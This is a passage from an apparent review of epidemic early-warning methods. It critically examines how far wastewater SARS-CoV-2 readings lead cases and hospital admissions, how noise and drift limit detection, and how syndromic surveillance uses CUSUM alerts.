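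In *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*, Ocagli, Zambito and colleagues (2025) tested weekly samples from ten wastewater plants and used CUSUM charts to mark peaks. Between October 2021 and February 2022 they found five sewage peaks, each followed by a peak in cases, on average 5.2 days later. This figure is hard to trust because all five case peaks fell on a Monday and all five sewage peaks on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Each gap was therefore either 6 days (three times) or 4 days (twice), and these weekdays could produce the same average even if sewage did not lead cases.

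The pairing of sewage peaks with case peaks is also doubtful. The highest of the five sewage readings came on 4 January and the highest case count on 17 January, a gap of 13 days, which Ocagli and colleagues acknowledge was longer than expected. In a second period, from February to August 2022, the gaps averaged 6 days but ranged from 1 to 8. Cases and sewage both peaked on 28 June, but the researchers matched that case peak with sewage from the week before and that sewage peak with cases from the week after. When both series peak almost every week, every sewage peak will have a case peak soon after it.

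Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report a longer lead in Zhengzhou, central China, in *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* (May 2026). They analysed 526 samples taken once or twice a week at five plants between May 2024 and December 2025. They fitted a statistical model at every lag from 0 to 14 days and found the strongest association at 10 days. The association was significant at every lag for one of the two viral genes they measured, but not significant at most lags for the other. They then dropped the second gene and used the 10-day lag in their final model.

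Zhao and colleagues dated cases by the first symptom, which makes a 10-day lead very hard to explain as early detection. Omicron's incubation period is under 4 days on average, so most people who fell ill 10 days after a wastewater sample was taken had not yet caught the virus and could not have shed RNA into it. A more likely explanation is that waves last for weeks, so a high viral load today usually means many cases next week as well. That can still help a forecast, but the final model's close fit to the case curve is weak evidence that it does, because the model also contains a flexible time trend that can follow the waves without the wastewater data.

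The most careful test of whether wastewater leads cases found no reliable lead. Athreya, Ishtiaq and colleagues (2026), in *Localized wastewater surveillance showed correlation but no early warning*, studied Bengaluru, an Indian city of 14 million, during its first Omicron wave, from mid-November 2021 to the end of January 2022. They worked out which of the city's 198 wards drained to which treatment plant so they could compare each plant's sewage with cases from the same neighbourhoods. Citywide, the correlation between viral load and cases reached 0.97. Viral load matched cases best with a lead of three days, both citywide and at the median plant.

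Athreya and colleagues reject those three days as an effect of interpolation. Each plant had only eight or nine samples. If a plant has a low reading on 22 December and a high one on 29 December, the interpolated curve starts rising on the 23rd, but nobody could have known about it until the 29th. They ran CUSUM on both versions of the data. By the interpolated dates, sewage gave the earlier alarm at 16 of 26 sites. When they moved each alarm to the next actual sampling day, the number fell to 5. At the Sarakki plant a 10-day lead became a 1-day lag, and at Kengeri an 8-day lead became a 5-day lag. Jakkur had the longest remaining lead, at 6 days, but averaging over a range of alarm thresholds turned it into a lag of almost 3 days.

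The virus may still have appeared in Bengaluru's sewers before it appeared in the city's case counts. Sampling every 7 to 10 days would miss a lead of two or three days, and the city was already on alert for Omicron, with plenty of tests available. But the study shows that a weekly programme in a well-tested city gave officials no dependable head start.

### Sewage against hospital admissions

Hospital admissions come later in the illness than most tests, so wastewater should lead admissions by more than it leads cases. Admissions also depend less on whether people get tested, and by 2023 US case counts were too patchy for a good comparison. *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater* (Schenk, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) used 29,364 measurements taken from 189 plants in 40 states between May 2023 and June 2024. One laboratory analysed them all by the same method, which removes a common source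 of differences between sites. The period included two waves, which peaked around September and New Year.

For each of ten states, Schenk and colleagues averaged wastewater measurements across treatment plants, weighted by population, and compared the average with daily hospital admissions. In the table, a positive number means that the wastewater signal came before admissions. The lead measured by peaks is an average over the two waves.

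| State | Lead by peaks (days) | Lead by correlation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| California | 12 | 3 |
| Massachusetts | 12 | 4 |
| Alaska | 11 | 9 |
| Utah | 9.5 | 5 |
| Hawaii | 7.5 | 10 |
| New Jersey | 7.5 | 4 |
| Florida | 6.5 | 5 |
| Nevada | 2 | 2 |
| Nebraska | −3.5 | −4 |
| Idaho | −7.5 | 3 |
| Median | 7.5 | 4 |

Schenk and colleagues sum this up as a lead of 2 to 12 days, but that range leaves out Nebraska, where sewage peaked after admissions by both methods, and Idaho, where it did so by only one. Even in California, which had 57 plants, far more than any other state, the lead was 12 days by one method and 3 by the other. It is also unclear how Schenk and colleagues chose the states. They say they used the ten with the best population coverage and name Illinois and Kentucky among them, but they report results for Alaska and Nevada instead.

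The lead changed over time too. Across all the states, the median date of the sewage peak came 9 days before the median date of the admissions peak in the first wave and 4 days before it in the second. The laboratory method had not changed, but a hospital that learned in September to expect nine days' warning would have had less than that in January.

Some of the differences between states are probably noise, since Idaho had only three plants, Nebraska two, and Alaska and Nevada one each. Schenk and colleagues also found that readings varied more at small plants. In the fifth of plants serving the fewest people, one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 3.7, compared with 2.9 in the fifth serving the most. Both figures include the real rise and fall of the epidemic, but the difference makes sense. If one person in a thousand is infected, a city of a million has a thousand people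 shedding virus, while a town of 10,000 has only ten, so one heavy shedder there can move the reading.

All these leads are measured from the day of sampling to the day of admission, so they exclude delays in publishing the wastewater and admissions data. A lead of 4 to 7.5 days allows more time for laboratory delays than New Haven's 0 to 2 days.

### What lengthens and shortens the lead

Differences in testing probably explain more of the variation in lead times than anything else. Another analysis of Bengaluru's sewage, covering January to June 2022, found a 7-day lead. Athreya and colleagues suggest that limited testing in those months may be the reason.

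Canadian data show the opposite change, with a shorter lead after mass vaccination. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* cites leads of 5 to 10 days over diagnoses and 10 to 14 days over hospital admissions in Ottawa and Hamilton before mass vaccination. Afterwards the lead over diagnoses disappeared and the lead over admissions fell to 3 or 4 days, even though the correlations became stronger. The strength of a correlation therefore doesn't show how early a signal is. Immunity, variants and testing all changed during those years, so the comparison can't show which of them shortened the lead. *Catching a resurgence* (D'Aoust, Graber and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Ottawa, found leads of only 2 days over tests and 4 days over hospitalisations in 2020.

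A new variant can change how far wastewater runs ahead of cases. Omicron's shorter incubation period brings people to testing sites up to three days sooner than the original strain did, which shortens the lead unless shedding starts correspondingly sooner. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) compared five and a half years of measurements from one treatment plant in Montpellier, in southern France, with 15 health indicators. During the first Omicron wave, emergency care for suspected COVID-19 rose before the virus did in sewage, although the virus in sewage still rose before the share of tests that came back positive. But the study found no consistent difference between the leads before and after Omicron, and the leads varied far more from wave to wave.

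Wastewater gives a longer lead over outcomes that occur later in the disease, as one would expect. In Montpellier, Liabeuf and colleagues found average leads of 10 days over most indicators based on tests and 19 days over those based on hospital care, each with a spread of about a week either way. In Attica, the region around Athens, *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* reports leads of 5 days for cases, 8 for admissions and 9 for intensive care. Montpellier's leads are much longer than Attica's for similar outcomes, and nothing about the virus obviously explains the difference.

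Infrequent sampling makes turning points harder to date, and a poorly matched catchment can make cases appear to lead wastewater. Chen and colleagues list a study from Cape Town in which reported cases ran a week ahead of the wastewater signal. The study collected one bottle of sewage each Monday from a pumping station at the airport and compared it with cases in the whole city. Travellers and airport staff may well have caught the virus at different times from everyone else.

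### Choosing the best lag afterwards

A researcher who tries many time shifts and reports the best one will nearly always find a lead, especially if the search mostly covers shifts in which sewage comes first. The Zhengzhou analysis tested only leads of 0 to 14 days, so it could not have found that cases came first. The Veneto analysis matched each sewage peak to a later case peak. In Montpellier, Liabeuf and colleagues tested sewage leads of up to 30 days but lags of only up to 15, so sewage would have come first about two-thirds of the time if the best shift had fallen at random. It came first in 83% of the statistically significant results, which is better than chance but weaker evidence than the figure alone suggests. About a quarter of all their best shifts were not significant. The Bengaluru study, by contrast, searched 14 days in both directions.

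Publication bias probably adds to the problem. A ten-day warning makes a more attractive paper than no warning, and researchers who find no warning in a city's data may never write up the result. Researchers do publish some null results. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 12 of 27 studies found a significant correlation between sewage and cases, and the Bengaluru result appeared more than four years after the wave it describes. Nobody can count the unpublished analyses, so the size of the bias is unknown, but the typical published lead is more likely to be too long than too short.

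A fairer test would estimate the lag from one wave and check whether it holds in the next. Ocagli and colleagues could have done this with Veneto's second period, but they measured a new set of lags instead of testing the old figure. Another option is to look at what officials were told at the time. *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* did this for the autumn of 2022, when a new wave was beginning. In weeks 37 and 38, the national COVID-19 report described infections as flat or slightly falling, while the sewage programme reported a slight increase. In weeks 39 and 40, the national report described infections as "stable", while the sewage programme again reported a tendency to increase.

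That is better evidence of useful warning than most of the correlations, though it covers only one wave in a country that had already cut back its testing. Wastewater gave no early sign that the previous wave was declining, as expected when people keep shedding virus for weeks. The Norwegian wastewater data also fluctuated from week to week in ways that did not appear in any clinical measure. When a reading rose, programme staff could not tell at the time whether infections were growing or that sample just happened to be high.

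## Noise in wastewater data and the time it takes to filter out

Staff in Norway's pilot had to wait for more samples to tell a real rise from random noise, which scatters readings around the true level. Averaging more samples reduces the noise, but waiting for each one shortens the warning. The relationship between readings and infections or reported cases can also drift. The same reading corresponds to more infections if infected people begin to shed less virus, and to fewer reported cases if fewer of them get tested. Taking more samples doesn't correct drift, because it affects them all in the same direction.

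### Why readings from one plant vary

Van Boven, Hetebrij and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of SARS-CoV-2 circulation revealed by a nationwide sewage surveillance programme*, analysed more than 46,000 measurements from the Netherlands' 317 treatment plants. They fitted a smooth curve to each plant's viral load and estimated how far single readings fell from it. The standard deviation was 0.353 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a single reading could be five times too high or too low. The load changed 100-fold to 1,000-fold between the epidemic's low points and peaks, which makes the waves obvious in hindsight. But if infections double every week, a week's growth is well within the scatter of single readings.

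Colman and Kao (2025), in *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation*, suspect that most of the noise comes from a few heavy shedders. Faeces don't mix evenly with the water, so a sampler may collect a large amount of RNA from one person. Suppose n infected people each contribute an amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The total then has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so the noise relative to the total is σ/(μ√n), which is ten times as large with 100 infected people as with 10,000. If this is right, relative noise is worst at the start of a wave, when a warning is most useful. Colman and Kao suggest testing this by running two samplers at the same plant half an hour apart, but haven't done so.

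People also travel in and out of a catchment, and trucks deliver the contents of septic tanks to some plants. *Human viral nucleic acids concentrations in wastewater solids* adds that solids contain clumps with more or less virus than the material around them. In rural Kentucky, one plant received sewage from holding tanks that emptied only when full, so staff had to time their samples to the pumping.

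Rain seems to affect readings less than one might expect. Colman and Kao had enough flow data for 15 Scottish plants, and high flow coincided with unusually low readings at only five of them. At one of these, Meadowhead, an extra 100 million litres a day lowered the average reading by 0.41 standard deviations. *Coupling wastewater-based epidemiological surveillance and modelling of SARS-COV-2/COVID-19* (Joung, Mangat and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect of rain on concentrations in the Canadian cities it covered.

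In *Implementation and Early Outcomes of Laboratory Proficiency Testing Program*, Dutcher, Antkiewicz and colleagues (2026) measured laboratory error by sending 38 American laboratories wastewater to which they had added known viruses. Results for the same wastewater differed about 100-fold between laboratories, but results for three copies of a sample within one laboratory typically varied by only 12 to 30%. Because variances add, even 30% would account for only a seventh of the variance in the Dutch readings. The copies were tested together, however, so this range doesn't include changes in a laboratory's results from week to week.

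The differences between laboratories matter most when a programme switches from one to another, because the readings can jump overnight. Some of these differences were due to mistakes. In the second round, 25 of 36 laboratories needed follow-up about their calculations or records, and correcting errors such as wrong unit conversions changed some results by orders of magnitude.

Normalisation can add noise as well as remove it. Rogers (2025), in *Variability and Uncertainty in SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater-Based Surveillance Normalization*, reviewed 165 studies and found that flow at a plant typically varies within a factor of 10, while faecal markers such as PMMoV vary by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Dividing by a marker that varies more than the dilution it is meant to correct makes the result noisier. The added noise may be small at a large plant. In Montpellier, Liabeuf and colleagues found a correlation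 of 0.91 between flow-adjusted loads and PMMoV-adjusted readings.

### How many samples it takes to see growth

During exponential growth the logarithm of the load rises along a straight line with slope r, the growth rate. A programme can estimate r by fitting a line to the logarithms of its readings. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation s in natural logarithms, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is

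SE = s / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where tᵢ is the day of each sample and t̄ is the average of those days. For n samples taken d days apart, the sum equals d² × n(n² − 1)/12.

Suppose infections double every 7 days, so that r is 0.099, and a plant takes two samples a week. Five samples fall on days 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5 and 14. The squared distances of these days from day 7 add up to 122.5, whose square root is 11.07. Dividing s = 0.5 by 11.07 gives a standard error of 0.045, so r is 2.2 standard errors above zero. With four samples it would be only 1.5. If the programme requires two standard errors, it needs 14 days of data, by which time infections have quadrupled. With s = 1 it needs 8 samples over 24.5 days, by which time infections have grown 11-fold.

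The Dutch noise level lies between these two values. The table shows how long it would take to filter out that much noise at one plant, at different sampling frequencies, if infections double every 7 days.

| Samples per week | Samples needed | Days from first to last sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 7 | 15 | 14 |

Doubling the number of samples per week shortens the wait by only about a fifth, because the sum in the formula depends mostly on how long the series is. At a fixed sampling frequency, the sum grows roughly with the cube of the series' length. Halving the noise instead would shorten the wait by more than a third.

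These waits are also too short. With s = 0.5 and five samples, chance would leave the estimate below two standard errors in about 42% of real rises. Detecting four in five real rises takes six samples, which take 17.5 days to collect. The calculation also assumes that every sample dates from after growth began, which nobody knows at the time.

The two-standard-error threshold also produces false alarms. If infections are steady, the estimate will exceed it by chance 2.3% of the time. At two samples a week, that is two or three false warnings a year for each plant and about 240 a year for a programme with 100 plants, though many would come in runs because successive estimates share most of their samples.

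Case counts can show growth sooner than sewage data in this way, even when they start rising later. Suppose a city reports about 100 cases a day, and its case counts lag the sewage by six days. If the counts vary only by chance, the noise is about 10%, and four daily counts spanning three days are enough to show the growth. The growth would then be detectable in the case data nine days after the rise began in the sewage, compared with 14 days for sewage data with s = 0.5. Weekends and changes in testing make real case counts noisier, but doubling their noise would add only two days. Sewage data works better where case counts are small, unreliable or very late.

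### A growth estimate for Scottish treatment plants

Colman and Kao developed a method for estimating growth from noisy readings as they arrive. They used data from 122 Scottish treatment plants covering 82% of the population, with samples taken on two or three days a week between February 2021 and February 2023. One plant never had a positive reading, which left 121.

They assume that the expected amount of RNA, f(t), grows or shrinks exponentially, and that its growth rate changes abruptly on certain days, called change points. Between change points, f(t) is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They model each reading as a draw from a normal distribution with mean f(t) and variance D × f(t). D measures how unequal people's contributions are and equals σ²/μ in the notation used for heavy shedders above.

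The procedure first fits one exponential curve to the first few readings, then adds the remaining readings one at a time and adjusts the curve after each. Each time, it also tests a new change point somewhere after the previous one. It keeps the new change point only if this raises the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the readings under the model) by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 8, the readings have to be about 3,000 times as probable with the extra change point as without it, compared with about 400 times for a threshold of 6. The growth rate after the latest change point is the real-time estimate.

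A low threshold lets the estimate respond quickly but also makes it react to noise. Colman and Kao counted the separate periods in which the estimated growth rate stayed above zero. Below a threshold of 6, the count depended heavily on the exact threshold, and many of the periods were false alarms in which growth soon reversed. At 8 or above, the count was fairly stable, but the periods tended to begin later. They recommend a threshold between 6 and 8, which they chose using the full two years of data. They identified false alarms by how briefly the growth lasted, without an independent measure of infections. A programme starting in a new epidemic would not have two years of data for choosing a threshold, and it could not use this test for false alarms until it saw how long the growth lasted.

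To measure how far sewage data led hospital admissions, Colman and Kao applied the same method, with a threshold of 8, to admissions from the catchments of the ten largest plants. They then shifted one series of growth rates in time against the other. Averaged over the ten plants, the correlation was highest when sewage led by 2 days. Sewage led at six of the plants and gave no early warning at the other four. Colman and Kao warn that the method may sometimes detect a change only after it has appeared in admissions.

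Two days is shorter than the median leads of 4 and 7.5 days over admissions that Schenk and colleagues found in their American comparison, working from complete curves. Differences between countries and waves may explain some of the gap, but a shorter lead is to be expected when both signals must first pass a test for noise. The two days also don't appear to account for laboratory work, which could easily take that long.

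### Pooling plants, smoothing and sampling more often

Averaging measurements from several treatment plants reduces noise without requiring more days of sampling. If four plants have equal weight, independent noise and the same growth rate, their average has half the noise of one. At the Dutch noise level and two samples a week, that cuts the wait from 21 days to 14. Sixteen plants would cut it to 7 days.

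Epidemics don't grow at the same time everywhere. Van Boven and colleagues found that the timing of local peaks and low points differed by up to four weeks. At many Dutch plants, the viral load rose almost 1,000-fold between August 2020 and early 2022, while the national average rose only a little more than tenfold. Pooling data from different places therefore makes growth look slower and harder to detect, and can completely hide an outbreak in one town. Canada's public health agency partly avoids this by fitting its epidemic model to each plant separately, then weighting the results by population when averaging them.

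Norway's pilot began with 12 plants, each taking one or two samples a week, and combined their results into a national average weighted by population. *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* found that, during rises, the two datasets matched best when sewage led clinical data by one to two weeks. If the samples were as noisy as the Dutch ones and the plants were weighted equally, 12 plants would need about a week to show infections doubling every 7 days, so filtering out the noise could take between half and all of Norway's lead. The pilot cut the number of plants to five in December 2022, which under the same assumptions would lengthen the wait to ten and a half days at two samples a week.

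Smoothing reduces noise by averaging over time instead of space. The average of a plant's last four readings has half the noise of one reading. But with two samples a week, those readings are 5.25 days old on average, so the smoothed curve lags by the same amount, which nearly cancels a six-day lead. Smoothing also blurs turning points, and the choice of window can noticeably change the estimated growth.

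A model that allows for occasional extreme readings can avoid some of this. Lison and colleagues fit such a model to the raw data, and leaving out the outliers it identified made practically no difference to the results. The model estimates the effective reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. Infections grow when this number is above 1. In the winter of 2023/24, with about five samples a week, estimates for SARS-CoV-2 made in the week of the latest sample differed from the final ones by 0.06 to 0.09 on average. The number never rose above 1.19 at any plant, so these errors were up to about half of its largest rise above 1. After three weeks, the average error had fallen below 0.04.

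In *Rapid identification of COVID wastewater surges in the absence of case data*, Verhoeve, Lambert and colleagues (2026) took almost four years of daily samples from one American wastewater plant, deleted some to imitate less frequent sampling, and tested thousands of rules for declaring a surge. Identifying a surge took an average of 17.7 days with one sample a week, 13.7 with two, 11.8 with three and 3.8 with six. But accuracy was best at two to four samples a week and much worse at six. The best rule used two samples a week and took 10.6 days. It still missed the first Omicron surge in December 2021, didn't detect a rise that began in June 2022 until August, and detected nothing between August and October 2023, when the virus was clearly active.

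The extra data may have made the results worse because of the rules themselves. This is likelier than Verhoeve and colleagues' suggestion that something about this plant or about sewage in general may be responsible. The rules check for several rises in a row across windows with a fixed number of samples. With near-daily sampling, those windows cover only a few days, during which infections barely change, so noise determines the result. A rule that used the extra samples to fill a window covering the same number of days as before would not have this problem. The surges used to judge accuracy also came from the same noisy readings.

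The cost of sampling limits what most programmes can do. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Sampling Strategies for Wastewater Surveillance*, used daily data from 12 plants in Hong Kong and 38 in Shenzhen. Six well-chosen plants in Hong Kong and 18 in Shenzhen reproduced the citywide curves almost perfectly, and even in Hong Kong nearly every possible set of six had a correlation above 0.8 with the full set. With one sample a week, only 57% of the possible schedules exceeded 0.8, and Zheng and colleagues recommend three samples a week. *Wastewater-Based Epidemiological Surveillance in France* identifies two to three samples a week, on non-consecutive days, as the best balance of cost and performance.

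A high correlation doesn't show that the cheaper programme detects the start of a wave just as early. A city that stops sampling half its plants also can no longer tell where an outbreak begins.

### When the same reading comes to mean something else

Drift is easiest to recognise when we know when its cause began. Joung and colleagues compared virus levels in sewage with reported cases in Vancouver, Edmonton, Toronto, Montréal and Halifax. When Omicron arrived in late 2021, the two rose together. Testing sites could not keep up, and many authorities restricted PCR tests to vulnerable and high-risk people. Reported cases appeared to peak at about the time of the restriction, while virus levels in sewage stayed high or kept rising.

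In the United States the two measures diverged more gradually. In *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023) studied 268 counties from January to September 2022. They ranked each sewage reading against the plant's earlier highs and lows and tested how well the ranking picked out weeks with at least 200 reported cases per 100,000 people. They used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a week above that mark has a higher sewage ranking than a week below it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It fell from 0.95 in the first quarter to 0.84 in the second and 0.72 in the third.

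Varkila and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to home tests, whose results people rarely reported. That is probably part of the reason, but the third quarter was also harder to predict. In the first quarter, the middle half of case rates ran from 73 to 928 per 100,000. In the third, it ran from 129 to 238, so many counties were close to the cut-off and small errors could put them on the wrong side. Current case rates also became worse at predicting case rates two weeks later, and changes in sewage can't explain that.

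The percentage change in virus levels in sewage over 15 days did little better than chance in all three quarters, at 0.51 to 0.57. This is partly expected, because the measure tracks growth, and a county at the peak of a wave has many cases but no growth. Noise also weakens the match. Chen and colleagues note that the US national system suggests a 15-day window for reporting trends. With two samples a week and as much noise as in the Dutch data, a 15-day window can distinguish growth from no growth only if infections double in less than about 4.7 days.

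*Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Rural Kentucky, 2021–2023* (Keck, Adatorwovor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline at ten treatment plants serving between 2,430 and 35,575 people. Virus concentrations in sewage correlated significantly with reported cases at seven of the ten. They matched cases best during the Delta wave of 2021 and worst in the winter of 2022/23, under the Omicron subvariant BQ.1. A concentration of 200 copies per millilitre corresponded to 10 reported cases in a model of the first year and to 6 in a model of the second.

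Less testing could explain that change, but immunity and new variants may also have altered how much virus people shed. If people shed less in the second year, the same concentration came from more infections, and the share that went unreported grew by more than the two figures suggest. Some of the poor matches arose from differences in coverage rather than drift, because cases came from whole counties while some plants served only a small part of the county's population.

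The longest record comes from Montpellier, where Liabeuf and colleagues found that the median load fell from 86 trillion gene copies a day in the second wave to about 7.5 trillion in the later years. Lower infection rates explain only part of the fall. In the first Omicron wave, positive tests were unusually high relative to the sewage signal, and Liabeuf and colleagues cite a model in which people with Omicron shed 50 to 60% less virus in their faeces. The correlations fit this explanation. Sewage and the incidence of positive tests had an average correlation of 0.75 within single waves but only 0.41 over the whole pandemic, as one would expect if the relationship held within each wave but changed between waves.

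Drift does more harm to a warning based on the level of the virus than to one based on its growth. If a new variant halves the amount of virus each infected person sheds, a programme that issues a warning above a fixed level will need twice as many infections to reach it, for as long as that variant dominates. The estimated growth rate is wrong only while the change is under way. If shedding halves over 30 days, the estimate is too low by 0.023 per day during that period, so infections that double every 7 days seem to double every 9. An epidemic that doubles every 30 days would seem not to be growing.

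The Norwegian evaluation recommends surveys of how many people are infected, so that programmes can recalibrate their readings. Without these surveys, a disagreement between sewage and test data can be impossible to resolve. Liabeuf and colleagues report such a disagreement from July 2025 but describe it in two incompatible ways. Their results section describes a high peak in positive tests with no matching rise in sewage, while their discussion describes a brief, high peak in sewage with no matching rise in cases. They suggest that changes in shedding could explain either version, and that the mismatch in the second could also come from too little testing during the summer holidays or random noise when infections were few.

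## Symptom-based signals: what they catch early and what they confuse

Syndromic surveillance can detect an infection only once a person feels ill, and some people shed virus before then. But many of its records are electronic and reach health authorities within a day, with no sample to collect or test.

### Which signals should respond first

Web searches should rise first because they take a minute and cost nothing. An internet-connected thermometer can record a fever on its first day, and a symptom survey can pick it up in the next questionnaire. Carnegie Mellon University ran such a survey through Facebook and later tested whether signals of this kind improve COVID-19 forecasts. Medicine sales rise when people treat themselves, and helpline and ambulance calls rise when they want advice or urgent help. General practice visits tend to rise later because patients wait for appointments.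 Emergency department visits should rise last, since most people with a respiratory infection go there only if they get worse.

Getsova and Rangelova (2026), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, cite research in which unusual sales of fever and cough medicines appeared about 2.8 days before emergency departments noticed a rise in illness. Sales of diarrhoea remedies rose about two weeks before doctors confirmed outbreaks. But a Japanese study of pharmacy data found little benefit for tracking influenza. Sales probably work best as a signal where people usually treat themselves before seeing a doctor.

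*Success Factors of European Syndromic Surveillance Systems* (Ziemann, Fouillet and colleagues, 2016) compiles average leads for nine systems that track seasonal influenza. In the table, a positive number means the system showed the start or peak of the season before traditional surveillance did.

| System | Source of data | Lead (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| GETWELL, Sweden | Web searches | 1.5 |
| NHS 24, Scotland | Helpline | 1.0 |
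| 1177, Sweden | Helpline | 0.9 |
| NHS Direct, England | Helpline | 0.5 |
| SOS Médecins, France | Out-of-hours doctors | 2.5 |
| QSurveillance, England | General practice | −2.0 |
| Genoa, Italy | Emergency departments | 1.9 |
| Cantabria, Spain | Emergency departments | 0.5 |
| OSCOUR, France | Emergency departments | 0.0 |

All four systems based on searches or helplines gave some warning, but the longest leads came from French out-of-hours doctors and Genoa's emergency departments. Each system's lead was measured against a different benchmark, and a local system may look early because influenza reached its region before the rest of the country. The type of data is therefore a poor guide to how much warning a system will give.

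### From a complaint to an alert

Emergency departments are the most common data source for symptom-based surveillance. *Emergency department syndromic surveillance systems* (Hughes, Edeghere and colleagues, 2020) counted 115 such systems in 15 countries and territories, and found that most analysed their data daily. The record usually starts with the patient's main complaint, which staff enter on arrival as free text or from a standard list. Software then assigns the visit to a syndrome group, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness.

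The complaints included in a syndrome definition determine what it can detect. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* (Baum, Dörre and colleagues, 2025) presents a definition for Germany that counts a visit if the complaint was diarrhoea, nausea or vomiting, or if the doctor's diagnosis code was for an intestinal infection. It leaves out abdominal pain because that has too many other causes. Complaints are available sooner than diagnoses. Diagnoses are more specific, but some hospitals enter them late.

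The next step is to count the visits in each group every day. The seven hospitals in Baum and colleagues' study had about 3,710 visits a week, of which 2.1% met the definition. That is about 11 a day across all seven and fewer than two for the average hospital, so chance alone would make the daily count vary a lot.

To judge whether a count is high, a programme needs to know what to expect on that day. Zheng, Aitken and colleagues (2007), in *Potential for early warning of viral influenza activity in the community*, modelled influenza visits in New South Wales, Australia, in this form:

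log(expected count) = weekday effect + school-holiday effect + public-holiday effect + smooth curve over time

The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply on the ordinary one. If the curve gives 20 visits and Mondays run 20% above average, the model predicts 24 on a Monday. For live warnings, the curve has to be fitted to data from earlier years, because a curve fitted to the current weeks would rise with the outbreak and hide it.

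The programme then converts each count into a standardised excess:

z = (count − expected count) / standard deviation

The simplest rule gives an alert when z is above a fixed limit. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a limit of 2.33 gives 99% specificity. This rule works well for a sudden jump but can miss a slow rise. A moving average combines the last few values of z. A CUSUM chart, which uses the same kind of running score as the sewage studies, adds up small excesses. For normally distributed noise, the score is

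S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

The system raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold h. Each day it subtracts a small allowance k from S, so S keeps falling back to zero when counts are normal. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 4.

In a hypothetical week, a group of hospitals expects 36 visits for gastrointestinal symptoms on Monday (standard deviation 6) and 25 on each of the other days (standard deviation 5).

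| Day | Visits | Expected | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 39 | 36 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Tuesday | 30 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wednesday | 32 | 25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thursday | 31 | 25 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Friday | 34 | 25 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Saturday | 33 | 25 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The CUSUM chart gives an alert on Saturday, although no single day comes near the one-day limit of 2.33. Monday has the most visits but is hardly unusual. A three-day moving average with 99% specificity would give an alert on Friday, when it reaches 1.47, above its limit of 1.35 (2.33 divided by √3). With these settings and independent noise, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once every 340 days.

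### The cost of watching many streams

A health department usually monitors many counts at once. Tracking ten syndromes at each of 20 hospitals produces 200 data streams. If the department checks each stream daily with 99% specificity, it should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the streams are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on 87% of days. If two real outbreaks begin each month and the system catches both, only 2 of about 62 monthly alerts, or 3%, will correspond to real outbreaks.

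Reducing false alarms to one a week would require a specificity of 99.93%, which would raise the limit for z from 2.33 to 3.19. On a day with 25 expected visits, it would then take 41 visits to trigger an alert instead of 37, so the system would miss more small outbreaks. CUSUM charts with the settings above would give about four false alarms a week across the 200 streams.

Staff can ignore an isolated alert in one hospital and investigate when case counts rise together in neighbouring hospitals or across related syndromes. This removes many chance alarms, but not false alarms caused by a holiday or news story that affects every hospital at once.

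### How much warning emergency data give

Baum and colleagues compared emergency visits from January 2019 to June 2023 with laboratory-based reports of norovirus, rotavirus, salmonella and campylobacter infections. Visits correlated most strongly with reports from the following week, at 0.73 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.85). The correlation was only 0.22 for people over 80, perhaps partly because COVID-19 can cause diarrhoea in older patients.

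The reports were grouped by the week authorities received them, and Baum and colleagues attribute the one-week lead to slow reporting. Weekly data also can't distinguish a lead of five days from one of nine. Only 7 of 43 emergency departments had records complete enough to use, so a national system would have to work with much less complete data. The study tested how well the two series matched over four and a half years, but not whether an alert would have detected any particular outbreak.

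A high correlation can also arise because both series follow the same long-term swings. Both German series fell in the first half of 2020, when infections were probably rarer but people also avoided hospitals. Zheng and colleagues cite a case in which monthly deaths from heart disease in the United Kingdom had a correlation of 0.67 with the tonnage of oranges imported into Britain. The correlation disappeared once researchers removed trend and season from both series.

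To avoid such false matches, Zheng and colleagues subtracted their baseline from daily influenza diagnoses at 49 emergency departments between 2001 and 2005. They did the same with laboratory-confirmed cases and correlated what was left. Emergency visits led by three days, but the correlation was only 0.06. The researchers tested more than 40 time shifts, so about one would be expected to look significantly positive by chance. The results for single years are better evidence. The best leads were four, three and four days in 2003, 2004 and 2005, although they were 11 and 18 days in 2001 and 2002.

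Their correction may be too strict for judging early warning. The smooth curve was flexible enough to follow each winter's epidemic, so subtracting it removed most of the rise that officials want to detect and left mainly day-to-day fluctuations. In the raw data for 2003, emergency visits rose and peaked before laboratory cases. Most laboratory cases were also dated by the day of the swab, but results then took a median of four days to reach health authorities, while most emergency diagnoses were available within a day. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimated that emergency visits had a real-time lead of six or seven days.

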